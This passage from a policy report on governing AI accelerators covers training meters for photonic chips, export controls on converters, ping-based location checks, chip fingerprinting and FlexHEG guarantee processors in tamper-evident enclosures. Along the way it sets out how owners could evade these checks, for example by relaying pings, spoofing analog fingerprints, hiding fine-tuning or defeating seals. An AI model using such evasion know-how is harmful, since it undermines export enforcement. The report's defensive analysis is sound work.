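The meter on the example chip would have to count only blocks with new contents, not every weight write, because the chip reloads weights constantly even during inference. A 4,096 × 4,096 layer takes up 256 blocks, and the chip holds five at a time. The controller could hash each block as it loads it and compare the result with a stored list. A model with 70 billion 8-bit weights has about 1.07 million blocks, and a 32-byte hash of each would take up 34 megabytes. The same hashes would recur during inference, while each step of ordinary training would replace most of them. This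 method too is inferred from the hardware and is not a published proposal.

The method has trouble with attention, which multiplies two matrices that the model has just computed, so one of them must be loaded as if it were new weights. Zhu, Ning and colleagues simulated an attention test that multiplied four input vectors by a matrix of 512 × 1,024 new numbers. On the example chip, that matrix would fill eight new blocks, each used for only four vectors. In a training step on 4,096 words, each new block of ordinary weights would be used for at least 4,096 vectors. Inference with attention could therefore load far more new blocks per vector than the weight updates of training do.

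Devices that are slow to load new weights avoid this confusion because they cannot run attention efficiently. One common photonic design, a mesh of interferometers, needs a calculation to convert a matrix into component settings. Zhu, Ning and colleagues put this at about 1.5 milliseconds for a 12 × 12 matrix on an ordinary processor, and a core running at 1 GHz could process 1.5 million vectors in that time. Phase-change materials, which some photonic chips use to hold weights without power, also wear out with repeated writing. The owner of such a chip has to load the weights once and reuse them for as long as possible, so frequent new weights would stand out.

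But few developers would choose such a chip for training. They would want one of the newer designs that can change weights as fast as inputs, in one case at more than 40 GHz. The ratio is therefore most reliable on the chips least likely to be used for training. Even on those chips it misses some fine-tuning, because a developer can leave the original weights in the slow core and train a small set of additional weights on the digital processor beside it. The core would then record no updates. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tested a version of this disguise on GPUs, alternating small updates of this kind with inference.

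The alternative, a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's that uses power and memory readings, would need new data for each kind of chip. When they trained their classifier on a single consumer GPU and tested it on data-centre GPUs, accuracy often fell below 50%. An analog accelerator differs from a GPU much more than those GPUs differ from each other.

### Export controls on converters

Governments have controlled exports of fast data converters for decades because radar and electronic warfare depend on them. The American rules are in entry 3A001 of the Commerce Control List, which follows a list agreed by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty countries that coordinate export controls. The entry sets limits by resolution and sampling rate. Recent versions cover 8-bit ADCs above 1.3 billion samples a second and 16-bit ADCs above 65 million, while the limits for DACs start at 10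 bits. A separate paragraph covers chips that combine fast ADCs with circuits to store or process the results.

The example chip's 8-bit ADCs take a billion samples a second, which is just below the limit. A version running at 10 GHz would exceed it, so that chip might need an export licence because of its converters even if 3A090 did not cover its analog cores.

The export-control entry for converters is a useful precedent for metering because exporters already have to state a converter's resolution and speed, and inspectors can test both on a bench. Together with the size of the core, these figures give its peak rate. However, the limit applies to each converter separately, so a chip could carry 1,280 ADCs just below it and none would be covered. A rule for analog accelerators would have to add up the converters on a chip, as TPP does for processing units.

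## Verifying where a non-GPU accelerator is

An export licence names a destination, but a controlled chip can leave that destination or never reach it. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. A chip often passes through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to the user, and any of them can divert it. In one case that Bloomberg uncovered, more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

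The best-developed way to catch such diversions is ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed replies. The timing works for any device that can answer a message. With accelerators other than GPUs, the difficulty is confirming that the accelerator itself sent the reply, because other parts of the server can often answer just as well.

### From a reply time to a distance

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (April 2024) set out the method. It relies on trusted servers, called landmarks, in known places.

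A landmark sends the chip a new random number each time, so that the owner cannot prepare the reply in advance, and times the signed answer. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 4 ms, or 2 ms each way, puts the responder within 400 km of the landmark. Other landmarks do the same, and the chip must be inside all of the resulting circles.

Each millisecond of the round trip, including any time the chip spends signing, adds 100 km to the bound on the chip's distance from the landmark. If the landmark subtracts an allowance for signing, an owner who finds a way to sign faster than the allowance can keep the chip beyond the bound, by up to 100 km for each millisecond saved.

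A verifier could instead calculate the distance using the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed. The 4 ms reply would then put the chip within 600 km of the landmark. After testing this method with real ping times, IAPS estimated that it might fail to confirm the locations of more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are.

IAPS's example uses a landmark in Osaka. A message from a chip in a Tokyo data centre takes 4.665 ms to reach it, so the chip is at most 933 km away. A circle of that radius around Osaka includes South Korea but stops just short of China. If the buyer resells the chip to a company in Shanghai, the message takes 24.24 ms, the radius grows to 4,848 km, and the check can no longer rule out China. If the calculation used the speed of light in a vacuum, even the Tokyo chip's circle would have a radius of 1,400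 km and reach Shanghai, so an honest owner would fail the check.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

An owner can delay a chip's reply or send it by a longer route, but cannot make it travel faster than light. A fast reply is therefore evidence that the chip is near the verifier, while a slow reply could come from anywhere. For example, an owner could make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in São Paulo by delaying its replies, but could not make a chip in São Paulo appear to be near Osaka.

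To prove that it is outside China, a chip therefore has to respond quickly to a landmark far enough from the border. A slow response to a server in China is not proof. The nearest Chinese territory is roughly 950 km from Osaka, so the landmark there could clear only chips with a round trip under about 9.5 ms. The Tokyo chip, at 9.33 ms, would barely pass. A slower chip might be smuggled or just have a poor connection, so regulators would need to follow up or place a landmark nearer to it.

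Owners can remove some delay, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. IAPS traced a packet that travelled 11,050 km from Moscow to New York, which are 7,500 km apart. A private fibre line avoids such detours, and IAPS puts the rent at $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. The line would make an accelerator appear closer than it is if the landmark converted time into distance using typical internet speeds, but not if it assumed 200 km per millisecond. Even a perfectly straight fibre from Shanghai to Osaka would need 13.6 ms for the round trip. A straight radio link could in theory take 9.1 ms, which is just inside the limit, but an ordinary smuggler could not build one across the East China Sea.

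The method is much weaker close to a border. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a landmark in Gdansk would have to require a reply within 1 ms to rule out Kaliningrad. Attackers could also target the landmarks. IAPS cites research in which an adversary who controlled a third of them shifted the estimated position by about 700 km.

### How pings compare with other checks

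The most thorough comparison of location methods is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They assessed physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation, which includes pings, satellite positioning and inferring a chip's place from the networks it connects to. They found only pings and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Many of the other methods failed on security. For example, IAPS cites a demonstration in which researchers faked GPS signals with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals also rarely reach the inside of a data centre.

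The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, but the researchers still recommend them for following up leads from pings.

CSET is more cautious about the overall value of location checks. It expects them to improve enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warns that their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Location checks would make smuggling more expensive, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter.

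The chips are a larger problem than the landmarks. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critique from a free-market think tank, draws on CSET's report, which considered networks of 39 to 500 landmarks. At the highest prices that IAPS gives, even 500 servers would cost less than $5 million in their first year. But some export-controlled chips lack a secure enclave to protect a signing key. Signing the replies in software would be cheap but not very secure. Signing in hardware would be the most secure, but would leave out every chip already sold. CSET recommends signing in firmware as a compromise.

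Two of CSET's recommendations matter especially for TPUs and Trainium: a single body should know where every chip is meant to be, even after it changes hands, and a certified third party should run the landmarks to avoid conflicts of interest. Google's reported system for tracking its own TPUs does not meet the second recommendation, because Google makes the chips, owns most of the buildings that house them and would also time the replies.

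CSET also finds that the cost advantage of pings grows with the number of chips in use, so it is probably smaller for a photonic company with a few hundred cards in the field. The company would have to develop a signing system for very few devices, and inspectors could visit many of the sites in person.

### Tying the reply to the accelerator

A signed reply shows only where the signing key is. In Google's Private AI Compute, the keys are in the server's Titan chip, and on Amazon's cloud the Nitro system signs for the whole machine. If a buyer kept such a server in Tokyo and sent its accelerators to Shanghai, the server could still answer pings correctly. Its evidence of where the accelerators were would be only as reliable as its own check that they were still attached.

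A key on the accelerator's die solves this. If the accelerator signs the random number, it does not matter how many other machines relay the message, because each can only add time. Nvidia has built a version of this for its GPUs as an optional software update, which uses the chips' confidential computing features and times their communication with Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips*. In December 2025 Nvidia announced a customer tool called Fleet Intelligence, which could indicate the country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling (Newsroom America). A smuggler would have no reason to install optional software.

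Intel's driver for Gaudi cards can already request a signed report containing a random number, which is most of what is required for a location ping. The TPU 8tx probably has its own key, since its AMD host checks each TPU's identity. If that key stays unavailable to outsiders, the host's enclave could answer pings for the TPU. The enclave would then also have to time the TPU's replies, because otherwise the owner could lengthen the connection between them and move the TPU away from its host.

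On a photonic accelerator, the key would be in the digital controller. If the controller is separate from the photonic cores, an owner could leave it behind to answer the pings and run the cores abroad with another controller. Stacking the controller and cores in one package prevents this, for the same reason it protects a licence check.

Keys can also leak, and a small computer with a copied key could then answer location checks for a chip on another continent. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by its manufacturing irregularities instead. Another option is to seal the accelerator and a security chip inside one enclosure that shows if it has been opened.

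| Binding | What answers the landmark | How an owner could get around it | What a non-GPU accelerator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key on the die | the accelerator | extract the key | a die designed with a protected key |
| Physical fingerprint | the accelerator's irregularities | simulate them quickly enough | a fingerprint test written for that design |
| Sealed board | a security chip beside the accelerator | open the enclosure without leaving a mark | an enclosure and regular inspections |

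### Fingerprinting a GPU

Tee and Happel's test makes the processors inside a GPU race to increase a shared counter. Small differences between chips affect the order in which the processors reach the counter, and that order over many rounds is the chip's fingerprint. A number called a seed sets the delays in the race, so each seed gives a different fingerprint. Before a chip is sold, the maker would record its fingerprints for many seeds. A landmark would later send one of those seeds, time the reply and compare it with the record.

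One experiment tried to match runs to individual GPUs among 24 rented Nvidia H200s, using two seeds and ten runs per seed. Eight runs served as the record and the other two as tests. A single test run was matched to the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better match of two runs was right every time.

The 95% confidence interval for that perfect score extends down to 98.5%. At an error rate of 1.5%, a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce 1,500 false alarms per round. A larger fleet also contains more chips that resemble each other. The experiment picked the closest match among known GPUs, whereas a landmark has to reject chips and simulations that are not on its list. Tee and Happel say they still need to test more chips and check that fingerprints survive ageing, transport and temperature changes.

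Timing is a more serious problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and every millisecond saved allows the chip to be another 100 km away. An owner who made the test run 1% faster, for example by overclocking the chip, would save 29 ms and could move the chip 2,900 km without delaying the reply. A fingerprint this slow can help to identify a chip but cannot by itself provide a useful distance bound. One remedy may be to use a fast signature for the timing and a fingerprint for an occasional check that the key is still in the right chip, but this is an inference and would need testing.

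*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test for customers who rent GPUs and suspect that the provider has substituted another chip or misstated the GPU's location. An ordinary program measures how long each processor on the GPU takes to reach different parts of memory. It puts these results and network timings into a small file that anyone can check without a GPU.

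During six hours at full load on an Nvidia RTX 5090, the measurements typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles. The test also distinguished the RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, but these are different products with different numbers of processors. A check for smuggling needs to distinguish two chips of the same model, which is harder, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that such tests can do this.

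The location results show how much accuracy depends on having landmarks nearby. In one run, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the timings could not distinguish the claimed site in Sofia from Reykjavik. A test of an Nvidia B200 used 168 measuring points around the world. The nearest recorded a round trip of 0.79 ms, and the combined timings placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations.

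Alpay and Alpay seem too optimistic in arguing that the fingerprint also stops relays, in which a machine in the right city answers for a GPU elsewhere. The B200's timings came from connections to an open network port, which a machine can answer without using its GPU. A dishonest provider could have a decoy machine answer those connections and forward the slower memory test to the real GPU abroad. Storing both results in one file protects them from later changes but does not prove that they came from the same place.

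Both teams tested only Nvidia GPUs. Their tests depend on a GPU's many separate processors. A TPU passes data through large grids of arithmetic units in a fixed rhythm, so it may offer fewer races to time. A TPU test would probably have to measure memory or the links between chips, and Google would be much better placed than an outsider to write it.

### Could an analog core identify itself?

Analog cores vary more than digital chips because their irregularities directly change the results. The photonic fingerprints described earlier could tell two processors of the same design apart. Whether this variation would work for location checks is untested, and the reasoning here is inferred from how the hardware works.

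The main advantage is speed. At 1 GHz, a 256 × 256 core could process a thousand test inputs in a microsecond, which would add only 100 metres to the distance bound. Sending back the 256 kilobytes of readings over a 10-gigabit link would add about 20 km. A GPU fingerprint that takes seconds would add far more.

Temperature and drift would change the fingerprint, because heat shifts the phase of light in a photonic circuit and the conductance of a crossbar's cells changes with age. The maker could record each chip at several temperatures, as Tee and Happel suggest for GPUs. A landmark could also tolerate some slow drift. Even after the researchers adjusted one of those photonic processors to imitate the other, 29% of the answer bits differed, compared with about 3% between repeated answers from one chip. If a landmark accepted answers with up to 16% of their bits wrong, halfway between 3%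 and 29%, ageing could change another 13% of the bits before the landmark rejected a genuine chip.

Recalibration causes more trouble because its purpose is to cancel the irregularities that make up the fingerprint. The test would therefore have to run with fixed, uncorrected settings, in a mode that the owner could not alter. In crossbars, a cell also ends up at a slightly different conductance each time the chip writes a weight to it, so the test would need a few rows of cells that nobody ever rewrites. If a maker instead registered a new fingerprint after each recalibration, an owner could use the update to swap in another chip. To prevent that, the controller would have to sign each update, and the scheme would again depend on a key.

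Even a perfectly stable core would be easy to imitate. It does something close to a matrix multiplication, so the owner could feed in 256 simple inputs, average repeated readings, and work out the true value of all 65,536 weights. An ordinary GPU near the landmark could then calculate the replies to a thousand test inputs in microseconds and add a little noise. This would violate Tee and Happel's requirement that nobody can produce the fingerprint in time without the chip. Cells whose current is not proportional to the voltage would be harder to copy, but designers try to avoid such cells because they make the arithmetic less accurate.

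Device variation in an analog array is therefore a poor replacement for a key, but it could help an inspector, or a controller that already has a protected key, check that the package still contains the original core.

### Chips that cannot reply

A chip in a crate has no power and cannot answer a ping, so the method cannot locate chips while they move between sellers. Companies used to have employees follow shipments and account for each sealed crate, a practice that Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls expensive and open to abuse. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists checks that governments could have in place within about a year. Regulators could also set a date by which each chip must first report. A chip that never came online would then be worth investigating, provided that one body kept the list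 of chips.

For legitimate data centres with no outside connection, the Commerce Department could require the on-site audits that the Chip Security Act lists as an alternative to pings. An auditor could bring a portable landmark and ping the accelerators over a short cable inside the building. The timing would show that the keys were on the premises, and the check would be quicker than opening servers and reading serial numbers. It would work for a TPU, a photonic card or a GPU, as long as the device could sign. Smugglers can also keep chips offline, so regulators could not accept the lack of a connection as an excuse without a visit.

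### The critics

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips are inside servers in opaque, many-layered infrastructure. This is a good argument against tracking every chip continuously, but export enforcement needs only an occasional ping reply that shows the chip is on the permitted side of a border. A chip that signs its own replies can do so from inside any server. The objection is stronger for accelerators without a key on the die, because the surrounding infrastructure would have to answer for them.

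The R Street Institute is more worried about security. It argues that a network path into the secure enclave would expose the data the enclave protects, and that attackers could flood the landmarks with traffic or manipulate delays. The first risk depends on the design. The chip does not need its own network connection, because the host can pass it the random number and carry back the signature, as in ordinary attestation. New signing firmware could still contain bugs, and it might get less testing on a young company's analog chip than on Nvidia's chips. An attack on the landmarks would mostly cause missing reports, which would become dangerous if a regulator made chips shut down whenever they failed to report.

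The CAIS Action Fund answers the privacy objection by noting that the software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, and that chip operators already record each GPU's power use and temperature. That is convincing if the system only pings chips. A central list of where every chip belongs would be more sensitive, because it would show how much computing power each company owned.

Tech Policy Press points out that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American cloud company's customers, or it might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and a ping would return the same result in both cases. This limit matters even more for TPUs and Trainium because most of their users rent them remotely. A TPU could pass every location check for years while a customer in a restricted country trained models on it,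 and only the cloud provider's customer records would show it.

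## Adding a guarantee processor and a tamper-evident enclosure

Keys, meters and permit checks are hardest to remove when a chip's maker designs them into the silicon. That is impossible for accelerators already in use, but a separate secure processor, called the guarantee processor, can be added to the board. It monitors or controls the data going into and out of the accelerator, and an enclosure around both makes it hard to interfere with them unnoticed.

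The most developed proposal of this kind is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a concept from David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues turned it into a design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024), and a three-part series followed in 2025. The designs use Nvidia GPUs as their main example but depend as little as possible on the accelerator's internals, so much of the work could carry over to TPUs and photonic boards.

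### The proposal, part by part

The guarantee processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions can reach the accelerator, so it can record the traffic, encrypt it or block it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* calls a component in this position an interlock. The processor also holds a private key, so it can sign statements about the accelerator's work. A developer could use such statements to prove that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the exact number or the model's design.

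*WADJET* (2026) describes a small interlock for a non-GPU accelerator, a matrix multiplier on a programmable chip. A hardware gate is the only connection between the host processor and the accelerator's control registers. The gate releases a job only if an approving authority issued it, and only after verifying the whole job. It also prevents the operator from running a job twice or out of order. The design treats the operator's software as potentially hostile, as a regulator would have to. However, the gate fixes the memory addresses a job uses but not their contents, so an operator could put different weights there unless another system protected the data.

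The enclosure contains the accelerator, its memory and the guarantee processor. Without the enclosure, an owner could wire around the guarantee processor. If sensors detect a breach, a response circuit erases the keys, and the device can no longer sign anything. The circuit could also disable the accelerator permanently, for example by discharging capacitors into it or by blowing fuses inside the chip. Only the capacitors would work with existing accelerators, because the maker has to design the fuses into the chip. On a photonic board, destroying the controller would leave the cores usable with a different one. The response would have to damage the cores as well, perhaps by burning out the small heaters that tune them.

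The rules are software, so they can change after the device is sold. The device accepts an update only if enough of the authorised parties have signed it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) leaves open who those parties are. They could be the owner alone or a group of states. Replacing the whole system might need a large majority, while changing one number within a preset range might need fewer signatures. An update can also change who approves later updates.

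Owners could ignore an update they dislike, so a device that enforces rules might have to stop working unless it receives a new version every three months or so. A device that only attests doesn't need this expiry, because its signed statements show which version of the rules it checked.

In Dalrymple's stricter original vision, each device would enforce an agreed set of rules by itself and report nothing, and the authorities wouldn't need to know who owned it. Petrie and colleagues (2025) concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because a chip can't detect malicious intent and nobody could justify trusting an untried device without occasional inspections. Inspectors need to know where the devices are, so the scheme needs a register of owners and locations.

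### What the processor has to know about each accelerator

A guarantee processor can count and encrypt bytes without interpreting them. To check a claim about the computation, it also needs the accelerator's instruction format and access to the accelerator's memory.

Accelerators differ most in their instructions. Nvidia's proprietary drivers translate programs into the GPU's machine instructions. TPUs support fewer operations, mostly on large blocks of numbers, so their instructions would probably be easier to follow. For a photonic board, the relevant instructions are the commands that tell the digital controller to do things like load a block of weights or send vectors through a core, and each maker has its own commands.

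*Technical Options* proposes a common language for describing the work accelerators do, with software that translates each accelerator's instructions into it. It estimates about 20 person-years for the language and its checking system and about four for the translation tools. If each new type of accelerator needed another four, supporting it would take about a fifth as much labor as building the language and checking system.

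The guarantee processor's access to memory depends on the accelerator maker's cooperation. Nvidia lets other devices read a GPU's memory directly, although its confidential mode blocks this. On a photonic board, the guarantee processor could read the weights and calibration tables in digital memory but not the physical settings of the core. On a crossbar, it would need the controller's log of weight writes.

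The network card is probably the easiest place to retrofit a guarantee processor in a GPU server. Data-centre operators can already replace one maker's card with another's, and many cards contain programmable processors and encryption circuits. *SADRA* (2026), a design for controlling access to shared computing resources, points out that such cards can check every remote request at full network speed while keeping the checks out of reach of the host's software. Amazon's Nitro cards and Nvidia's BlueField already do security work in this position.

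However, a network card can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. In Nvidia's NVL72 rack, 72 GPUs exchange data over direct NVLink connections, and the network cards carry only traffic between racks. Google links much larger groups of TPUs directly to one another, so a guarantee processor on the network card would miss far more of a training run's traffic. It would have to sit on Google's own links instead, which would require Google's help. A photonic card in a server slot is simpler. The slot may be its only connection to the rest of the system, in which case a guarantee processor between the card and the slot would monitor everything that enters or leaves the card.

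The table shows how much of the system would carry over. The TPU and photonic columns are inferred from how the hardware works.

| Part | GPU | TPU | Photonic board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor, keys, clock and update rules | shared | shared | shared |
| Instruction translator | for Nvidia's instructions | new, but for fewer operations | new for each maker's controller |
| Memory access | direct, except in confidential mode | needs Google's help | digital memory only |
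| Link connection | network card, or NVLink for more detail | Google's chip-to-chip links | server slot, if the card has no other port |
| Enclosure | sensors shared, shape and cooling new | sensors shared, shape and cooling new | also needs openings for fibre and a plan for lasers |

Monitoring further from the chip avoids most of this work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places a gateway at the edge of a whole cluster. The gateway cleans up each data packet and computes its fingerprint, while optical splitters let observers see what the untrusted components are doing. The design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust, and it would work the same way for GPUs, TPUs and photonic boards. However, it fingerprints only what enters and leaves the cluster, so a regulator would still need another way to check the computation inside.

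### How much data it has to carry

The closer the guarantee processor is to the chip, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3 terabytes a second with its memory, 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink, and 128 gigabytes a second over PCIe, its connection to the rest of the server.

Encrypting this traffic is the heaviest routine task. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting and authenticating one byte takes roughly 75 simple operations. An H100 can do 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so the work is equivalent to this share of the chip's capacity:

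share = bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15)

| Traffic | Speed | Share of an H100's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| Memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |

Dedicated encryption circuits could lower these figures. Current network cards encrypt up to 100 gigabytes a second. An interlock on NVLink would need about nine times that capacity, and encrypting memory traffic would need 30 times. Memory traffic doesn't need encrypting if the memory is inside the enclosure.

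If the processor cannot keep up, it could authenticate a random sample of the traffic. An attacker who altered many packets would probably be caught, but the traffic would no longer be confidential, and the guarantees would be harder to reason about.

The hypothetical photonic chip with five cores has 1,280 input channels, each taking a billion 8-bit numbers a second, for a total of 1.28 terabytes a second. If the outputs are also 8-bit, they double this to 2.56 terabytes a second, nearly as much as an H100's memory traffic. A guarantee processor at a PCIe slot would carry at most 128 gigabytes a second, or 5% of that. This load would be easy to handle, but most of the numbers would move between the card's own memory and the cores without passing through the guarantee processor, so it would need a meter in the controller to measure how much work the cores had done.

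### Building the enclosure

The usual sensor is a mesh, a fine conductor that winds back and forth through the enclosure's walls. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through the mesh or peels it back. Other sensors detect sudden temperature changes, disturbances in the supply voltage, radiation or laser light. Another method sends radio waves around the inside and detects changes in how they reflect, but tests of the prototype have used only metal probes. A battery keeps the sensors running when the power is off.

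AI accelerators differ from existing sealed security processors mainly in how much heat they give off. Petrie and colleagues (2024) calculated that a 700-watt, 820 mm² chip losing its heat through 2 centimetres of copper would be 42°C hotter than the outside. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Instead of relying on conduction through solid metal, a closed loop of coolant inside the enclosure could pass its heat to outside coolant through an exchanger in the wall. In an air-cooled design, the air could flow through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe.

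Photonic boards have different problems, inferred here from how the hardware works. Heat is probably not the worst. The example chip's converters and amplifiers give off about 48 watts, which would produce a temperature difference of only about 3°C over the same area of copper. The laser and the digital electronics would add more heat. But the cooling has to be steady, because temperature affects both the core and the tamper sensors' readings.

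Optical fibres have to pass through the wall, and each needs a gap in the mesh. A fibre is thinner than a millimetre, and filling the gap with hard resin would make it difficult to reuse. The data in the fibre matters more than the gap. Nobody can encrypt the analog values that travel as light between photonic cores, so the enclosure has to contain the whole optical path from the modulators to the detectors. Any fibre that leaves the enclosure should carry only digital data that the guarantee processor has already encrypted.

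The laser could go inside or outside the enclosure. If it is inside, the guarantee processor can stop the cores simply by turning it off, since they cannot compute without light, but the sealed board becomes useless when the laser wears out. An external laser is easy to replace, but the owner controls its light and could vary the brightness to feed numbers into the cores, bypassing the metered converters. A detector just inside the enclosure could check that the incoming light is steady. The board's own stray light might also set off sensors meant to catch laser attacks. Sensors that ignore that wavelength would avoid false alarms but would not detect an attack that uses it.

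The need for repairs limits how many accelerators one enclosure should hold. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. If 2% of accelerators failed each year, an enclosure of eight would have a 15% chance of at least one failure in a year, and an enclosure of 72 a 77% chance.

Makers could include spares so that nobody has to open the enclosure. This is harder for TPUs than for an NVL72 rack, because TPUs pass data to one another across a grid, and a dead chip disrupts the routes. For photonic accelerators, one card per enclosure seems best for now, because the operator could replace a failed card as a whole unit, and routine recalibration needs no access to the inside.

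### Tamper-evident or tamper-proof

The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an early statement of the idea, required that even sophisticated physical tampering either fail or leave the device permanently inoperable. *Technical Options* recommends starting with enclosures that are only tamper-evident. These are enough for verifying past behaviour, as long as inspectors can reach the devices and a violation does not have to be stopped at once. They probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. Guarantees about future behaviour need stronger protection, because visible damage will not deter a state that openly abandons a treaty.

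An intermediate option derives the device's secret key from the electrical properties of the mesh. Opening the enclosure changes the mesh and destroys the key, so the device can no longer decrypt something the accelerator needs, such as its firmware. This is weaker on a GPU because the same firmware works on every chip, so one leaked decrypted copy would unlock them all.

An analog accelerator could avoid this problem by encrypting its calibration table. Each chip has a different table, so a leaked one would unlock only one device. An owner could still try to recalibrate the core from scratch, and supplying calibration only to licensed owners has the same weakness.

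Banks keep their keys in similar devices called hardware security modules, which are sealed processors that erase their secrets when someone opens them. *Technical Options* counted four devices with the highest US government rating for physical security, from IBM and Private Machines, and reported no known public break of any of them. Researchers did extract keys from an older IBM model, the 4758, but they exploited the banking software it ran and never opened the case. A strong enclosure would likewise not protect against a flaw in the guarantee processor's own code.

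Payment terminals are a closer comparison for accelerators that leave their maker's buildings, because the terminals spend years in places the bank does not control. They also have sensors that detect opening, but they have to be cheap. In 2008 researchers at the University of Cambridge showed they could tap card data inside two widely used terminals, in one case with a paper clip.

Nuclear inspectors seal containers and equipment and check the seals on later visits. Some Cold War-era seals can apparently be defeated, but *Technical Options* argues that defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing would still be difficult, particularly with cameras running.

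That argument depends on how many devices a cheater needs. Suppose a site has 10,000 sealed boards and inspectors always recognise a broken seal. If the owner has opened 100 boards, checking about 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the owner needs to open only 20, as might be the case for bridging separate clusters, inspectors have to check about 1,400 for the same chance.

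### Time, cost and prototypes

Retrofitting is attractive mainly because it is faster than redesigning chips. *Technical Options* estimates that makers would need one to four years to add a guarantee processor to all leading designs, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A separate team could develop a retrofit for $10 million to $100 million and deploy it within two to four years if integration went smoothly.

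A tamper-evident enclosure would take an estimated 2 to 10 person-years of work, with usable results in one to three years. Designing the guarantee processor would take another 10 to 40 person-years. With the software for recording and checking computations, the whole programme would need at least 50 to 90 person-years. An optimistic schedule within these ranges is one to two years for development and another year to produce and retrofit the devices. A project that started now would then finish between late 2028 and late 2029. Each new type of board would need its own enclosure, so a photonic version would probably come later.

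The series originally aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks out of reach. In April 2026 Ansari still listed FlexHEG among the mechanisms that require research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. That is slightly harsh, because parts of the system exist. Petrie and colleagues (2024) reported work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. A prototype from the FlexHEG effort also measures an accelerator's power use in fine detail. Neither meets the security requirements of the full design.

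Commercial products may supply some of the missing parts. Sugue (2026) reported in *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* that AMD had bonded a protective layer of sensors to the back of a programmable chip. The chip will not start if someone removes or tampers with this layer. AMD is targeting defence, infrastructure and finance customers, who often build costly custom enclosures. Programmable chips can control photonic cores, as in the system of Zhu and colleagues, so a photonic company could perhaps buy a protected controller instead of designing one. The cores would still need an enclosure, because otherwise an owner could connect them to an unprotected controller.

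### Objections and replies

Data-centre operators are likely to object to the loss of performance. Ansari points out that nobody has published a figure for how much performance is lost by routing all of a chip's input and output through another processor. The encryption estimates suggest a loss of a few percent for a GPU's links, but they leave out delay, which matters when thousands of chips wait for one another. Placing the processor on the network card reduces the loss, because the card already handles that traffic, but the processor then gets less information about what the accelerators are doing. As a rough guess, *Technical Options* puts the acceptable increase in cost at 1% to 2% in ordinary use, 5% where regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level political support.

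A more serious objection is that whoever sets the rules could abuse them. Requiring signatures from several states makes this harder, but as with the permits described earlier, a few states could block everyone by refusing to sign. Dalrymple's *flexHEG* (2025) requires that there be no covert surveillance channel. Petrie and colleagues (2025) also keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

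A further safeguard would always let owners return to a version with a fixed, minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size. But nobody could fix a security flaw in that version without the owners' cooperation.

Using the devices only for verification removes most of the danger, as with other forms of attestation. A government could still demand the statements and punish owners who refuse, so Petrie and colleagues (2025) go a little too far in arguing that verification alone would give states no new coercive power. However, the owner would know what the government was asking for. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the technology to have its most distinctive advantages in international governance. A domestic regulator can often get what it needs from cloud providers, with less hardware and less risk of abuse.

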